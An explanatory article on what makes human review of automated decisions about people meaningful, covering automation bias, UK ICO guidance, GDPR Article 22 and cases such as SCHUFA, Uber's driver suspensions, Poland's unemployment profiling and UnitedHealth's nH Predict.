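# Meaningful human review of automated decisions about people

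## What human review of an automated output is

Human review of an automated output is a person's assessment of something a computer system has produced about someone else, such as a score, ranking, label, flag or recommendation. Employers, banks, insurers and benefit offices use such outputs to decide whom to hire, lend to, insure or pay, and many say that a human checks the output first. These checks vary widely in thoroughness. One recruiter may read an application next to its score and feel free to disagree with the score, while another clicks "reject" down a column of low scores without opening any applications, and both can truthfully report that a human took part.

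The *affected person* is the applicant, worker, claimant or customer the decision is about. The *reviewer* is the human who assesses the output, and an *override* is the reviewer's decision to depart from it. Review matters most for a *significant decision*, one that has a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, such as the loss of a job or a refusal of credit.

### From recording to rejection

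In an invented case, a woman applies for a job at a hotel reception desk and records video answers to a set of questions. A software tool analyses her face and voice and labels her "low enthusiasm". This label is an *emotion inference*, an automated conclusion about what a person feels. Other tools draw such conclusions from the body, physiology or text. The label lowers her overall suitability score into the red band. A human recruiter sees the red score on a dashboard and rejects her. The traffic-light scores come from a case study in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of a 2026 recruitment report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

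The full process runs from data to output, human review, decision, notice, challenge and new decision. An error at any stage carries into the later stages unless someone there catches it.

The data here are a video file. A weak microphone can flatten a voice, and a badly placed webcam can make an applicant seem to look away. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Citron collected many examples of similarly mundane faults that had serious results in US government systems. Between 2003 and January 2006, software that compared air travellers' names with a terrorist watch list sent federal officials tens of thousands of matches, more than half of which concerned the wrong person.

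Rules or a statistical model turn the data into the output, and these can be wrong. Citron found that programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. One of them made the system refuse Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law contained. The interview tool infers "low enthusiasm" from the candidate's face and voice, then infers "unsuitable for reception work" from "low enthusiasm". Either step can fail alone. Even if the tool read her mood perfectly, that would not prove she was unsuitable for the work. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that a pattern that fits most of a population may not fit a particular member of it (ADM stands for automated decision-making).

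The recruiter could catch any of this, but one obstacle is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Citron blamed it for the vast numbers of wrong benefits decisions issued in Colorado, California and Texas, even though workers there reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions. Her evidence proves that review failed but is weaker on why. She took her definition of automation bias from aviation psychology, and she reported that Colorado's workers entered fake data to get around the system, while officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. Those workers had noticed the errors but could not correct them directly.

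Reviewing an output is therefore separate from making the decision. In Florida in 2005, the online benefits form had no option for a relative to apply on a child's behalf, although state law allowed it. Workers could not overrule the form because it was the only way to apply. The hotel's recruiter may be similarly unable to overrule the dashboard if it has no way to move a candidate marked red forward.

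People also need clear notice of how a decision was made so that they can contest it. An applicant whose rejection email only thanks her for her interest doesn't learn how the system labeled her, so she cannot reply that her microphone was faulty. Too many notices can also confuse people. One Colorado family received seventy-one conflicting notices about its Medicaid benefits in six months.

If she finds out and objects, someone has to be willing to doubt the output. In a case Citron describes, a matching system had named the wrong man as the parent who owed $206,000 in child support, and he and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince the district attorney's office of the mistake. A successful challenge also has to lead to a new decision. If the employer runs the tool again on the same recording, it will probably get the same red score, and if the employer takes too long, someone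 else will already have the job.

### Supporting a decision and making one

Vendors often present interview tools as decision support, meaning the tool informs a human who makes the decision. Whether this is true depends on what the recruiter does with the output. The ICO found that most of the employers it engaged with (over thirty, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*) believed they were using their tools this way. Their hiring managers looked at scores on a dashboard and picked candidates by hand. But the regulator frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers.

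In the traffic-light case study, the manager is trained to review every score. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, may read some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those red rejections as *solely automated decisions*, meaning that no human plays a meaningful part in them, even if a human clicks the button. In the ICO's contrasting example, the tool supports a recruiter's decision. The recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and interview answers, has CVs and other material to hand, and then decides on each candidate.

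The same recruiter using the same tool can therefore make a supported decision about a green candidate and put through a solely automated one about a red candidate. The distinction applies to each decision about each person, so it can't be determined from the product's description.

It is unclear how common the problem is. The ICO's chapter reports what it found among "most" employers but gives no counts. It also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% automated rejections entirely, but a company that sells background checks ran it.

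In some automated steps, the system applies a decision that has already been made rather than making one. In an example from the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a business chooses to accept only certain payment cards, and the software applies that choice. A filter that removes applicants who lack a compulsory licence looks much the same. A finding of "low enthusiasm" is different, because somebody or something has to evaluate the applicant to reach it.

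### Before the decision and after it

The timing of human review matters as much as its depth. *Human involvement* means that a person takes part in making the decision before it takes effect. *Human intervention* means that a person reconsiders an automated decision afterwards, at the affected person's request. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance published for consultation on 31 March 2026, tells organisations not to confuse the two. A recruiter who watches the recording before sending the rejection is involved in the decision, while a colleague who reopens the file because the applicant has complained is intervening.

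In UK law the two work almost as alternatives. Meaningful involvement takes a decision outside the special rules on automated decisions. Without it, a significant decision falls under those rules, and the employer owes the applicant four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to give her point of view, human intervention on request, and a way to *contest* the decision, meaning to dispute it and have it decided again with a possible change of outcome. The ICO lets employers choose either route. If an employer mistakes a glance at the output for meaningful involvement, the applicant is rejected without proper human consideration and then isn't offered the safeguards, because the employer believes a human made the decision.

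Spot checks leave the unchecked decisions without any human involvement, and they are not intervention because the affected person did not trigger them. The tool's designers do not count as involved, because they finished their work long before this applicant started recording.

The recruiter, reviewing before the decision, has a long list of candidates, a score for each, and no complaint to suggest that anything is wrong. The colleague, reviewing afterwards, has one case and the applicant's own account of it, which may include facts the tool never had. The organisation may also prefer to defend the decision it has already made. The ICO wants this later reviewer to consider both the original data and whatever the person adds, and it sets a limit of one month for a response, with up to two more for complex or multiple requests. That wait may be tolerable for a benefit claim but could easily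 be too long for a job vacancy.

### Where the requirement came from

The idea is older than machine learning. In December 1977 the French parliament completed a data protection law, which became the Act of 6 January 1978. Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing any decision that assessed human conduct on an automated profile of the person. Administrative bodies and private organisations could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision of this kind. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when the results were used against them.

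Few countries copied this until the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 required member states to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of, for example, their work performance or creditworthiness. The word "solely" was immediately a problem because humans write every program, so on a strict reading no decision would qualify. In *Minding the machine*, Lee Bygrave (2000) proposed a looser reading, under which the word covers any case where a person has no real influence on the outcome, even if the organisation formally attributes the decision to that person. A quarter of a century later, the ICO takes much the same approach to the red candidates.

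Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, preserved the right. The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new version allows solely automated decisions in more circumstances, as Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* explains, so the safeguards matter more.

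Citron based her approach on American constitutional law, which requires government, but not private businesses, to give people notice and a hearing before taking away important interests. She proposed "technological due process," under which agencies would keep audit trails of the facts and rules behind each automated decision, train hearing officers about automation bias, and require those officers to explain in detail any reliance on a computer's output.

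She also found a flaw in how American courts decide what procedure a person is owed. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court weighs the person's interest and the likely benefit of extra procedure against the government's interests, including cost. Having an expert examine an automated benefits system is very expensive for one claimant's case. But once the expert finds a faulty rule, programmers can correct it for every later claimant at almost no further cost. A court that looks only at the case before it therefore counts the full expense but only a small part of the benefit.

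Her argument makes the European approach look fragile. If reviewers mostly follow the computer, a system with a human in it differs little in practice from one without. A law that covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing then protects people only if someone checks what the human actually did.

### What each reason asks of the reviewer

Lawmakers and scholars have given three reasons for wanting a human to review automated decisions: accuracy, dignity and accountability. These are usually listed together, as if one competent reviewer would satisfy all three.

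If the reason for review is accuracy, the reviewer has to find mistakes. To do that, they need to know how the tool fails and have some information it did not use. Watching the applicant's video again might reveal a broken microphone, but it would not supply *corroborating evidence*, which is evidence for the same conclusion that does not derive from the output or the signal behind it. A former manager's reference could supply it. Accuracy is also a conditional reason for review. The ICO counts consistency among the benefits of automation because human decision-makers vary. If a recruiter's overrides turn out to be wrong more often than right, accuracy is a reason to have fewer of them.

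The dignity argument for human review applies whatever the error rate. When the European Commission first proposed the rule in 1990, it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and it worried about institutions judging someone solely by a "data shadow". Bygrave went further and suggested that being judged by a machine might, at least in some circumstances, be a significant effect in itself. On this view, the reviewer's job is to listen to the applicant, even if the red score was right. A bored recruiter's half-second glance seems to show her no more respect than the software did, so the dignity argument supports giving her a hearing, and a human click adds nothing.

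The Commission also feared that computer results would look so objective that a human decision-maker would give them too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Accountability requires a reviewer who has the authority to decide, gives reasons and can answer for them later. A note such as "Rejected: low score" is not a reason, because it only repeats the output. It also makes little sense to hold a recruiter responsible for a result they could not have changed.

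These tasks can conflict. If the recruiter telephones the applicant and listens to her case, she has taken part, but the recruiter's fondness for chatty people may also influence the decision and make it worse. A colleague who marks a transcript of her answers without seeing the label might judge her more accurately, but she would have no chance to defend herself. A manager could sign a careful statement of reasons without either speaking to her or marking the transcript.

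## When a human's part in a decision counts in law

EU and UK law have special rules that apply when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and no human plays a meaningful part in it. In hiring, lending and benefits, organisations can rarely dispute the first two conditions. The ICO, the UK regulator, counts online credit refusals, benefit awards and automated recruitment as significant. Other decisions, such as freezing a bank account, could be disastrous for one customer and barely affect another. In those cases, the ICO tells organisations to offer the safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably work out who will suffer. Disputes are therefore usually about whether a human played a meaningful part in the decision or only rubber-stamped it.

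An organisation that fails this test is worse off in the EU than in the UK. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits significant decisions that are solely automated unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The UK dropped that general ban on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D replaced it, but the new articles do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

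A British employer may now let software reject applicants by itself if the employer offers the safeguards, with two limits. The employer cannot justify the processing as a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a list of public-interest purposes approved in advance. It also cannot use special category data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, in a solely automated decision unless it has the person's explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest. The public-interest route also requires that a contract or a law call for the decision.

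### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, uses personal characteristics and a statistical method to calculate how likely someone is to repay a debt, and sells the score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It told her the score and described the method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

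The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that the bureau makes an automated decision when it produces the score, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. This can be so even if a clerk at the lender signs the refusal. A Dutch government letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025), similarly describes the holding as meaning that a decision is automated if its outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even though a human takes the final step.

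The court was worried about a gap in protection. If the score had counted only as preparation for the lender's decision, the woman could have asked the lender for an explanation, but the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but would have owed her nothing under the rules on automated decisions. Treating the score itself as the decision makes SCHUFA responsible for explaining it.

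In the earlier hotel example, the ruling would matter most to the company that sells the interview tool. If the hotel's recruiter rejects nearly everyone the tool marks red, the vendor may itself be making automated decisions about applicants it has no contract with. Its legal position would then depend on how its customers behave. If it sold the same score to two hotels, one that follows the colours and one that reads every application, the score would count as a decision only at the first hotel.

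The court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". The case before it was easy to decide because the German court that referred it had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. A lender that follows the score in 70% of cases is harder to classify. Even a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether a clerk looked only at the score or examined the file and reached the same answer.

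Some readers took the ruling to mean that a human at the end of the process hardly matters. In the Dutch letter, the state secretary for justice, Struycken, answered a related question from a member of parliament, Ergin, who had asked whether the country's data protection authority was reading Article 22 more loosely than the court. Struycken said it was not. He wrote that a human can still take a decision out of Article 22, but only if they can judge whether the system was right to select the person concerned. That requires knowing how the automated process works and how much it influences the final decision. His letter concerns risk-selection tools in Dutch public administration, and it gives a government's interpretation of the judgment, which does not bind the courts.

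### The UK wording and the ICO's criteria

EU court judgments given since the end of 2020 do not bind UK courts, and Parliament chose different words. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The article's one pointer to what "meaningful" means is that anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The ICO says this matters because a reviewer may find a complex profile difficult to explain or challenge.

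The regulator's draft guidance of March 2026 fills in the rest with a list of criteria, which it says is not exhaustive. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
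- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every decision about a person, so the ICO rejects spot checks. The organisation should also keep a record of how the human took part.

A human's involvement does not count if it comes only before the software makes a decision or only after the decision is applied. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software profiles a customer's spending and repayments and immediately decides whether to offer a higher credit limit. A human looks at the case only if the customer complains. However good that review is, the decision is still solely automated, because the review starts after the software has applied it. A clerk who types in the data at the beginning does not change this either.

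A reviewer can have influence without authority, or the reverse. A junior recruiter who can add a comment that a manager sometimes reads has some influence but no authority. A senior recruiter may formally have full authority but never use it, because the dashboard by default hides candidates marked red.

A reviewer can meet the criterion about data without noticing that the data are wrong or incomplete. The ICO wants the reviewer to consider the data "on which the decision was based", which are the same data the system used. In one of its examples of adequate human involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and the HR manager reviews the system's data before issuing a warning. If the clock was wrong, or the employee had permission to come in late, the manager could not tell from the clocking-in data. She could meet every criterion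 on the list and still repeat the system's mistake. A recruiter who only rewatches the interview video is in much the same position.

All of this is still a draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, a law firm's note, recorded that the regulator expected to publish the final guidance that summer, but no final version appears to have come out by November 2026. The older guidance remains available, and the ICO says on its page *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that it will withdraw that guidance only once the new text is final.

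Since 12 May 2026 the ICO has had a statutory duty to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which they need not do with ordinary guidance. Lawyers do not expect the code to take effect before 2027. Until then, the criteria show how the regulator intends to read the law, though a tribunal could read it differently.

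### What the ICO found when it asked employers

The ICO's recruitment study gives some idea of how well real practice meets these criteria. Most employers in the study believed that their tools only supported decisions. The 30-odd employers took part voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. The ICO also drew on research on public attitudes and its earlier audits of companies that build recruitment tools.

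These tools often score applicants for "fit". Their algorithms analyse written applications or skills tests and weigh the qualities the recruiter has asked for, such as adaptability. The ICO notes that hiring managers and psychological specialists help configure the models, but it does not count that work alone as involvement in the later decisions about applicants.

Part of the ICO's finding is that employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many applications came in. This does not prove that managers did so, although the ICO also reports frequent evidence that they passed over low scorers. Employers who voluntarily let the regulator look at their hiring probably thought they were complying, so it seems unlikely that firms which did not volunteer do much better.

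The red, amber and green case shows how the test applies to each person separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 people apply for the hotel job and the tool marks 40 of them green, 60 amber and 200 red. The manager reads all the green applications and half of the amber ones, then rejects everyone else on colour alone. She has made 70 human decisions and 230 automated ones under the same written policy, and an auditor who read only that policy would find nothing wrong.

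The split also affects which errors the manager discovers. She will probably notice when the tool overrates someone, because she reads that application closely and may later meet the person, but she never finds out when it underrates someone. To her, the tool will then seem to err only by being too generous, so she will have no reason to open the red files.

The ICO expects employers who find this pattern either to give every candidate real review or to apply the safeguards. It also expects companies that build recruitment tools to review the tools' design and marketing, since many had not meant their scores to serve as decisions. This is a milder demand than in SCHUFA, where the company that produces the score may itself be the decision-maker.

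### Uber's drivers

Dutch courts have considered the rule in two cases against the ride-hailing company Uber, whose European headquarters are in Amsterdam. In the earlier case, four drivers challenged Uber for closing their accounts after its systems had flagged suspected fraud. Uber said a specialist team of employees had reviewed the flagged cases, and a district court accepted this in 2021.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had failed to show that its employees' part in deactivating drivers' accounts was much more than a symbolic act, and it treated the deactivations as automated decisions. In related cases, six Uber drivers and drivers for another company, Ola, had asked for their data and for an explanation of how the platforms' systems treated them. The court largely sided with the drivers. It ordered both companies to hand over specified data and meaningful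 information about some of their automated systems, as the news site netzpolitik.org reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*.

The district court and the appeal court heard the same account of a review team but reached opposite conclusions, because they required different amounts of proof. A company that relies on human review has to be able to show what its reviewers did, which is a practical reason to follow the ICO's advice about keeping records.

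The later case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. The CNIL passed the complaint to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), which fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. On 17 August 2026 the AP decided the part about automated decisions and fined the company €824,990,000. The only larger GDPR penalty is the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

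The AP found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Uber also told drivers too little about this, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Suspected fraud included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income," the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Toby Sterling's Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

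Uber disputes the facts as well as the size of the fine. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never closed those accounts permanently without human review, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation of any kind. It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The AP had not published a total for the automated suspensions, so the number of people affected remains unknown.

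Uber says that its policies include human reviews and a way for drivers to dispute a suspension. A review that follows a driver's complaint is human intervention, but it doesn't make the original suspension a human decision. Uber's argument that the suspensions were short is more relevant, because a short enough suspension might not count as significant. However, a few days without the app is a serious loss for someone who lives on each day's fares, and the AP evidently thought so.

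Neither the AP nor Uber had published the full decision when The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* appeared in August, so accounts of the AP's reasoning come from summaries, which do not quite match. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the CNIL attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". A legal commentary on Mondaq instead says the AP found that human review was possible but could not effectively change the outcome, and it ties this reasoning to SCHUFA. The CNIL is closer to the case, having taken part in examining the draft decision. If its version is right, the AP did not need to decide how much review is enough, because there was none.

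The CNIL's list of automated deactivations also leaves out permanent removals for fraud, which are the ones Uber says humans review. The Court of Appeal dealt with this kind of removal in 2023, so its ruling is probably more useful than the later fine for deciding whether a weak review counts, even though the fine drew far more attention.

Uber has since stopped the practices the AP objected to and has appealed. The EDPB noted on 8 October 2026 that there was still no final court decision. One factual question for the judges will be whether software ever permanently removed a low-rated driver without a person looking at the case.

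### California's shorter test

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The state's privacy law treats job applicants and workers as consumers, so the rules cover hiring and firing as well as lending, housing, education and healthcare.

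The regulations define human involvement in three parts. The human must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any part is missing, the business must give people notice, access to information about how it used the technology and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out.

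Most of this overlaps with the ICO's list, but California also requires the reviewer to look at any other information relevant to the decision, while the ICO's wording refers to the data the decision already rested on. The HR manager with the faulty clock would find the Californian rule harder to meet, because a record of the employee's permission to come in late is obviously relevant. The ICO is more explicit about timing and spot checks. It also wants reviewers to have training, while California requires that they know how to use the output, which a training certificate would not prove.

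Earlier drafts of California's rules would also have covered technology that supplied a key factor in a human's decision, such as a score that a reviewer relied on above everything else, which is close to the position in SCHUFA. The regulator narrowed the definition in 2025 after heavy criticism from business. A Californian lender can now give a score great weight and stay outside the rules if a competent person with authority has analysed it along with the rest of the file.

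### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The most important change concerns the contract exception. At present, an organisation relying on it has to show that the automated decision is necessary, which is difficult if a human could decide just as well. Under the Commission's text, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

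Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objected that a company could then justify automation merely by designing its business around it. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups that opposes much of the package, but her objection holds regardless. A lender that offers instant loans, for example, can always argue that it must automate its decisions to make them instantly.

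Member states were unconvinced too. In February 2026 the Cypriot presidency of the Council, the body that represents national governments, circulated a first draft that removed the change, according to netzpolitik.org's *Datenschutz-Reform*. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the deletion. The Council agreed its negotiating position that autumn. Neither The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists a change to Article 22 in that position. The deletion may therefore have survived, though both summaries could have left the clause out.

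As of November 2026, the European Parliament had not settled its position on the proposal, and negotiations with the Council could not start until it did. Members had submitted more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by the Austrian privacy group noyb. Article 22 still applied in its original form.

### Does the rule reward a token human?

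Critics of the test say that it encourages organisations to pretend that people make their decisions. An organisation that admits its decisions are automated takes on extra duties or, in the EU, may have to stop automating them. It can avoid this by paying an employee to sit at a screen and calling the result a human decision. Outsiders cannot see how long the employee looks at each file. The organisation also classifies its own decisions, so its mistakes will tend to be in its own favour.

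The ICO's first answer is that token human involvement does not count, and the Amsterdam ruling shows that a court can enforce this. But the rule helps only when someone discovers that the involvement was token. If an employer claims that a human decided, a rejected applicant is not told about the automation and has no reason to ask about it. Uber's drivers found out with the support of a human rights group and PersonalData.io, a Swiss organisation that helped them request their data. The fine came six years after their complaint.

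Employers in the UK do not need to pretend that a human rejected an applicant, because solely automated rejection is usually lawful if they apply the safeguards in Article 22C. A firm with 5,000 applications and two recruiters can say openly that software does the first sift, then have the recruiters review the applications of people who ask. This considerably weakens the motive to fake human review. It also suggests that the EU's stricter rule may give organisations a stronger motive, since a company there that admits to automation may be admitting to breaking the law.

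The motive remains, however, because the safeguards cost money and telling applicants that no human read their answers is bad publicity. The open route may also be unavailable for decisions that use special category data. An employer who does take the ICO's offer might remove imperfect reviewers who caught some errors, and rely on applicants to complain instead. Many applicants won't complain because they are busy applying elsewhere.

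An employer who is honestly unsure could review as well as it can and still offer every rejected applicant the safeguards. The ICO recommends something similar for organisations that cannot tell which of their decisions are significant. A firm whose reviews are real would lose little, since few of its decisions should need changing. If a firm refuses because too many people might ask for a human, that suggests its reviewers were doing little.

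Outsiders would still need a way to check the claim, and in the Uber cases the drivers relied on their right to see their own data. The proposed Digital Omnibus could narrow that right. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute tested the proposal against four past workplace cases, including those of Uber and Ola, and concluded that employers could more easily refuse a worker's request by arguing that it was really meant to gather evidence for an employment dispute. Their institute speaks for trade unions, and the exercise is hypothetical. But the drivers did use their data requests to build a case, so an employer might well refuse the same requests under the new wording.

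## Authority and time to change the outcome

Rules against token review depend on a careful reviewer being able to act on what she finds. The hotel recruiter in the earlier example might read a red-marked application, conclude that the tool is wrong, and still reject the applicant because disagreeing would take too long or count against her.

The reviewer's authority has several parts, and she can have some without the others. She needs the formal power to override, so the software and her job description must both allow her to move forward a candidate marked red. Overriding must also be practical, so it can't take far more effort than agreeing. She has to see the file before the outcome takes effect, and she needs protection from any penalty for disagreeing.

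The software's settings can take away a reviewer's formal power. If the vendor fixes the score that separates amber from red, the recruiter can overrule the score for one candidate at a time but cannot correct a threshold that is wrong for all of them. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), consulted on human review and summarised the replies in *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). Respondents asked whether organisations can make demands of outside developers or have to accept design choices that limit what reviewers can do.

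An employer can also let the recruiter override rejections but make doing so tedious. Suppose she can accept a rejection with one click but must justify every override in writing. If each justification takes five minutes, moving 24 red candidates forward takes two hours, and she will probably not act on her milder doubts. Employers have a fair reason to ask for justifications, since an override may come from a recruiter's prejudice, but agreement can be just as careless. Asking for reasons on a random sample of both overrides and agreements would let the employer check her decisions without making agreement the easier choice.

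Agreement targets restrict the reviewer more openly. If a manager expects recruiters to agree with the tool 95% of the time, a recruiter with 200 red files can overrule the tool on only ten of them, however many it got wrong. Managers can get much the same result without announcing a target, by questioning the recruiters who disagree most often.

A reviewer with none of these problems can still be too late to change the outcome. If the hotel fills its vacancies from the green list by Wednesday, a recruiter who reaches the red files on Friday can change a score but has no job left to offer.

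### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Job-centre staff in Poland had formal power to override a profiling tool used from 2014 to 2019, but apparently they rarely did. A counsellor interviewed each unemployed person at a computer, the software gave each entry 0 to 8 points, and the total placed the person in one of three profiles. According to the digital-rights yearbook GISWatch, the profile determined what help they could apply for.

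Jędrzej Niklas, writing for the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a study of the tool, reports that people in the third profile were excluded from most programmes and could not appeal. A counsellor's override was therefore almost their only remedy.

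The override rate usually reported is 0.58%, or about one case in 170. This figure comes from secondhand sources, so it is best treated as a rough guide. Yet in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that the system should change, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Niklas notes that the rules made it hard to change a person's category, which would explain why staff followed a tool they disliked.

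The counsellors may also have disagreed with the tool without overriding it. They chose the answers from a fixed list, with 22 options for the person's main obstacle to finding work. A counsellor who thought a profile was wrong could perhaps get a different one by changing an answer, much as the Colorado benefits workers entered fake data. The override rate could therefore understate how often counsellors disagreed with the tool.

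The ministry also advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its standard answers from the people they interviewed, to prevent abuse. This made the counsellors' job harder, because interviewees could not point out when a chosen answer didn't fit. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group that gathered statistics from 100 labour offices, recommended a right of appeal.

Before the tool was ended, the Human Rights Commissioner referred it to Poland's Constitutional Court, mainly because the government, and not parliament, had decided what data it could use. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces the behind-the-scenes decisions made in developing the algorithm. Those decisions shaped the profile of everyone in the queue, while a counsellor could only override profiles one person at a time.

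### Staff held close to a forecast

In the United States, a dispute over nursing-home care depends on whether staff were free to depart from a forecast. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide public health benefits, mostly to older people. naviHealth manages rehabilitation stays for several of these plans, including those of UnitedHealth Group, which has owned the company since May 2020. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients to predict, among other things, when the patient will leave the nursing home.

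Reporters at the health news site STAT found that naviHealth required case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and later narrowed this target to 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). Employees who did not keep to the predictions risked losing their jobs, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

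The forecast for one patient, whom STAT reporters Ross and Herman call Walter, was 16.6 days. One per cent of that is about four hours. STAT describes an overall target, however, so a case manager could presumably extend one patient's stay by shortening another's.

UnitedHealth denies that the forecast decides anything. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether a stay is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians who train for eight to twelve weeks when they join. UnitedHealth says that only these directors can refuse coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each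 patient individually without relying on nH Predict. A company spokesperson called the tool a guide for planning care and said the lawsuit has no merit, as quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

This account and STAT's could both be largely true. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of a patient's stay, although it says they set the schedule using their own clinical judgment. At each review, the coordinator either approves more care or refers the case to a medical director. Approving care past the forecast date in effect overrides the forecast, and a coordinator with a 1% target has a reason to avoid doing that. A physician could therefore personally sign every denial while the forecast still influenced which cases the physician saw, and when.

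Walter's records are harder to fit with the company's account. Two days before her payment denial, a naviHealth medical director, who was supposed to judge her case individually, cited the algorithm's 16.6-day estimate in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. The director may have cited the estimate without relying on it, and Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth.

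Families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims because Medicare law overrode them, but let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had stated in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the remaining question is whether they did.

In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its post-acute care coordinators. UnitedHealth must also disclose documents about its internal AI review board's oversight of nH Predict, but it does not have to produce the tool's source code and data. The court considered the employees' incentives, but not the code,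 relevant to a claim about who really made the decisions. According to STAT (2026), the plaintiffs won the vast majority of what they wanted.

The order also mentions a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is consistent with the families' case, but UnitedHealth started using the company and the tool at the same time, so the rise alone does not show how much was due to the forecasts rather than to a stricter contractor.

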